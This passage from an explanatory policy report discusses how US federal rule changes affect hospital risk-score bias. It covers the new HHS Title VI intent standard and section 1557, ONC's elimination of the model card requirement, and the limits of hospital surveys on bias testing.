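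LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that section 1557 also requires intent. The section 1557 rule on decision support tools still requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, which would make little sense if hospitals only had to avoid deliberate discrimination. Whether section 1557 requires intent remains unsettled, and the federal position is now much weaker than the one New York's officials took in 2019.

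The new Title VI rule may also affect how hospitals try to correct a score. It removes a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups a program had not served adequately. HHS argued that the old regulations encouraged "racial balancing". A hospital that added points to Black patients' scores would now take a greater legal risk. Replacing cost with a measure of illness is easier to defend, because the new model doesn't need race as an input and the hospital can justify the label by the program's purpose. Choosing a label's weights to maximize the number of Black patients selected, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues did in their experiment, would be harder to defend on those grounds.

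### The end of federal model cards

A separate federal rule gave hospitals more information about what a score predicts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how well it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. The disclosures became known as model cards, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label in a February 2026 letter to ONC.

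HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output and its intended use among the required items. The output corresponds roughly to the actual target and the intended use to the ideal target, so a hospital could complete the third step of the Playbook by reading the card. A card for the care-management score might have given the output as "predicted cost" and the intended use as "finding patients with complex health needs".

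A card alone might not have prevented the problem, because buyers could already have known that such scores predicted cost. A vendor could also report excellent results against the training label in the performance section. The requirement covered health record software, so it did not apply to a score that an insurer ran on its own claims data.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a rule that eliminates the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule is part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of certification. In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) describes the rule as much less sweeping than the original proposal. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14.

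According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule was published on October 28. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027. The old requirement was therefore still in force in early December 2026.

Hospitals will then have a duty to look for risky tools while vendors have less obligation to describe them. A hospital can still ask a vendor about its score, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights counts asking about inputs as a reasonable effort. The hospital would be safer making the answers a condition of purchase. The contract should require the vendor to name the training label, report any change to it, and let the hospital compare scores with outcomes by group.

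### What hospitals mean by testing for bias

In the 2024 survey by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 74% of American hospitals with predictive models in their health record systems said they had evaluated at least some of those models for bias. The figure excludes insurers and could include hospitals that checked only one of many models.

The survey also doesn't separate evaluations by outcome. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs by race could truthfully report testing its care-management score for bias, and it would have found almost none. A more useful survey would ask hospitals and insurers what label their most widely used score was trained on, what outcome they audited it against, and what they changed as a result.
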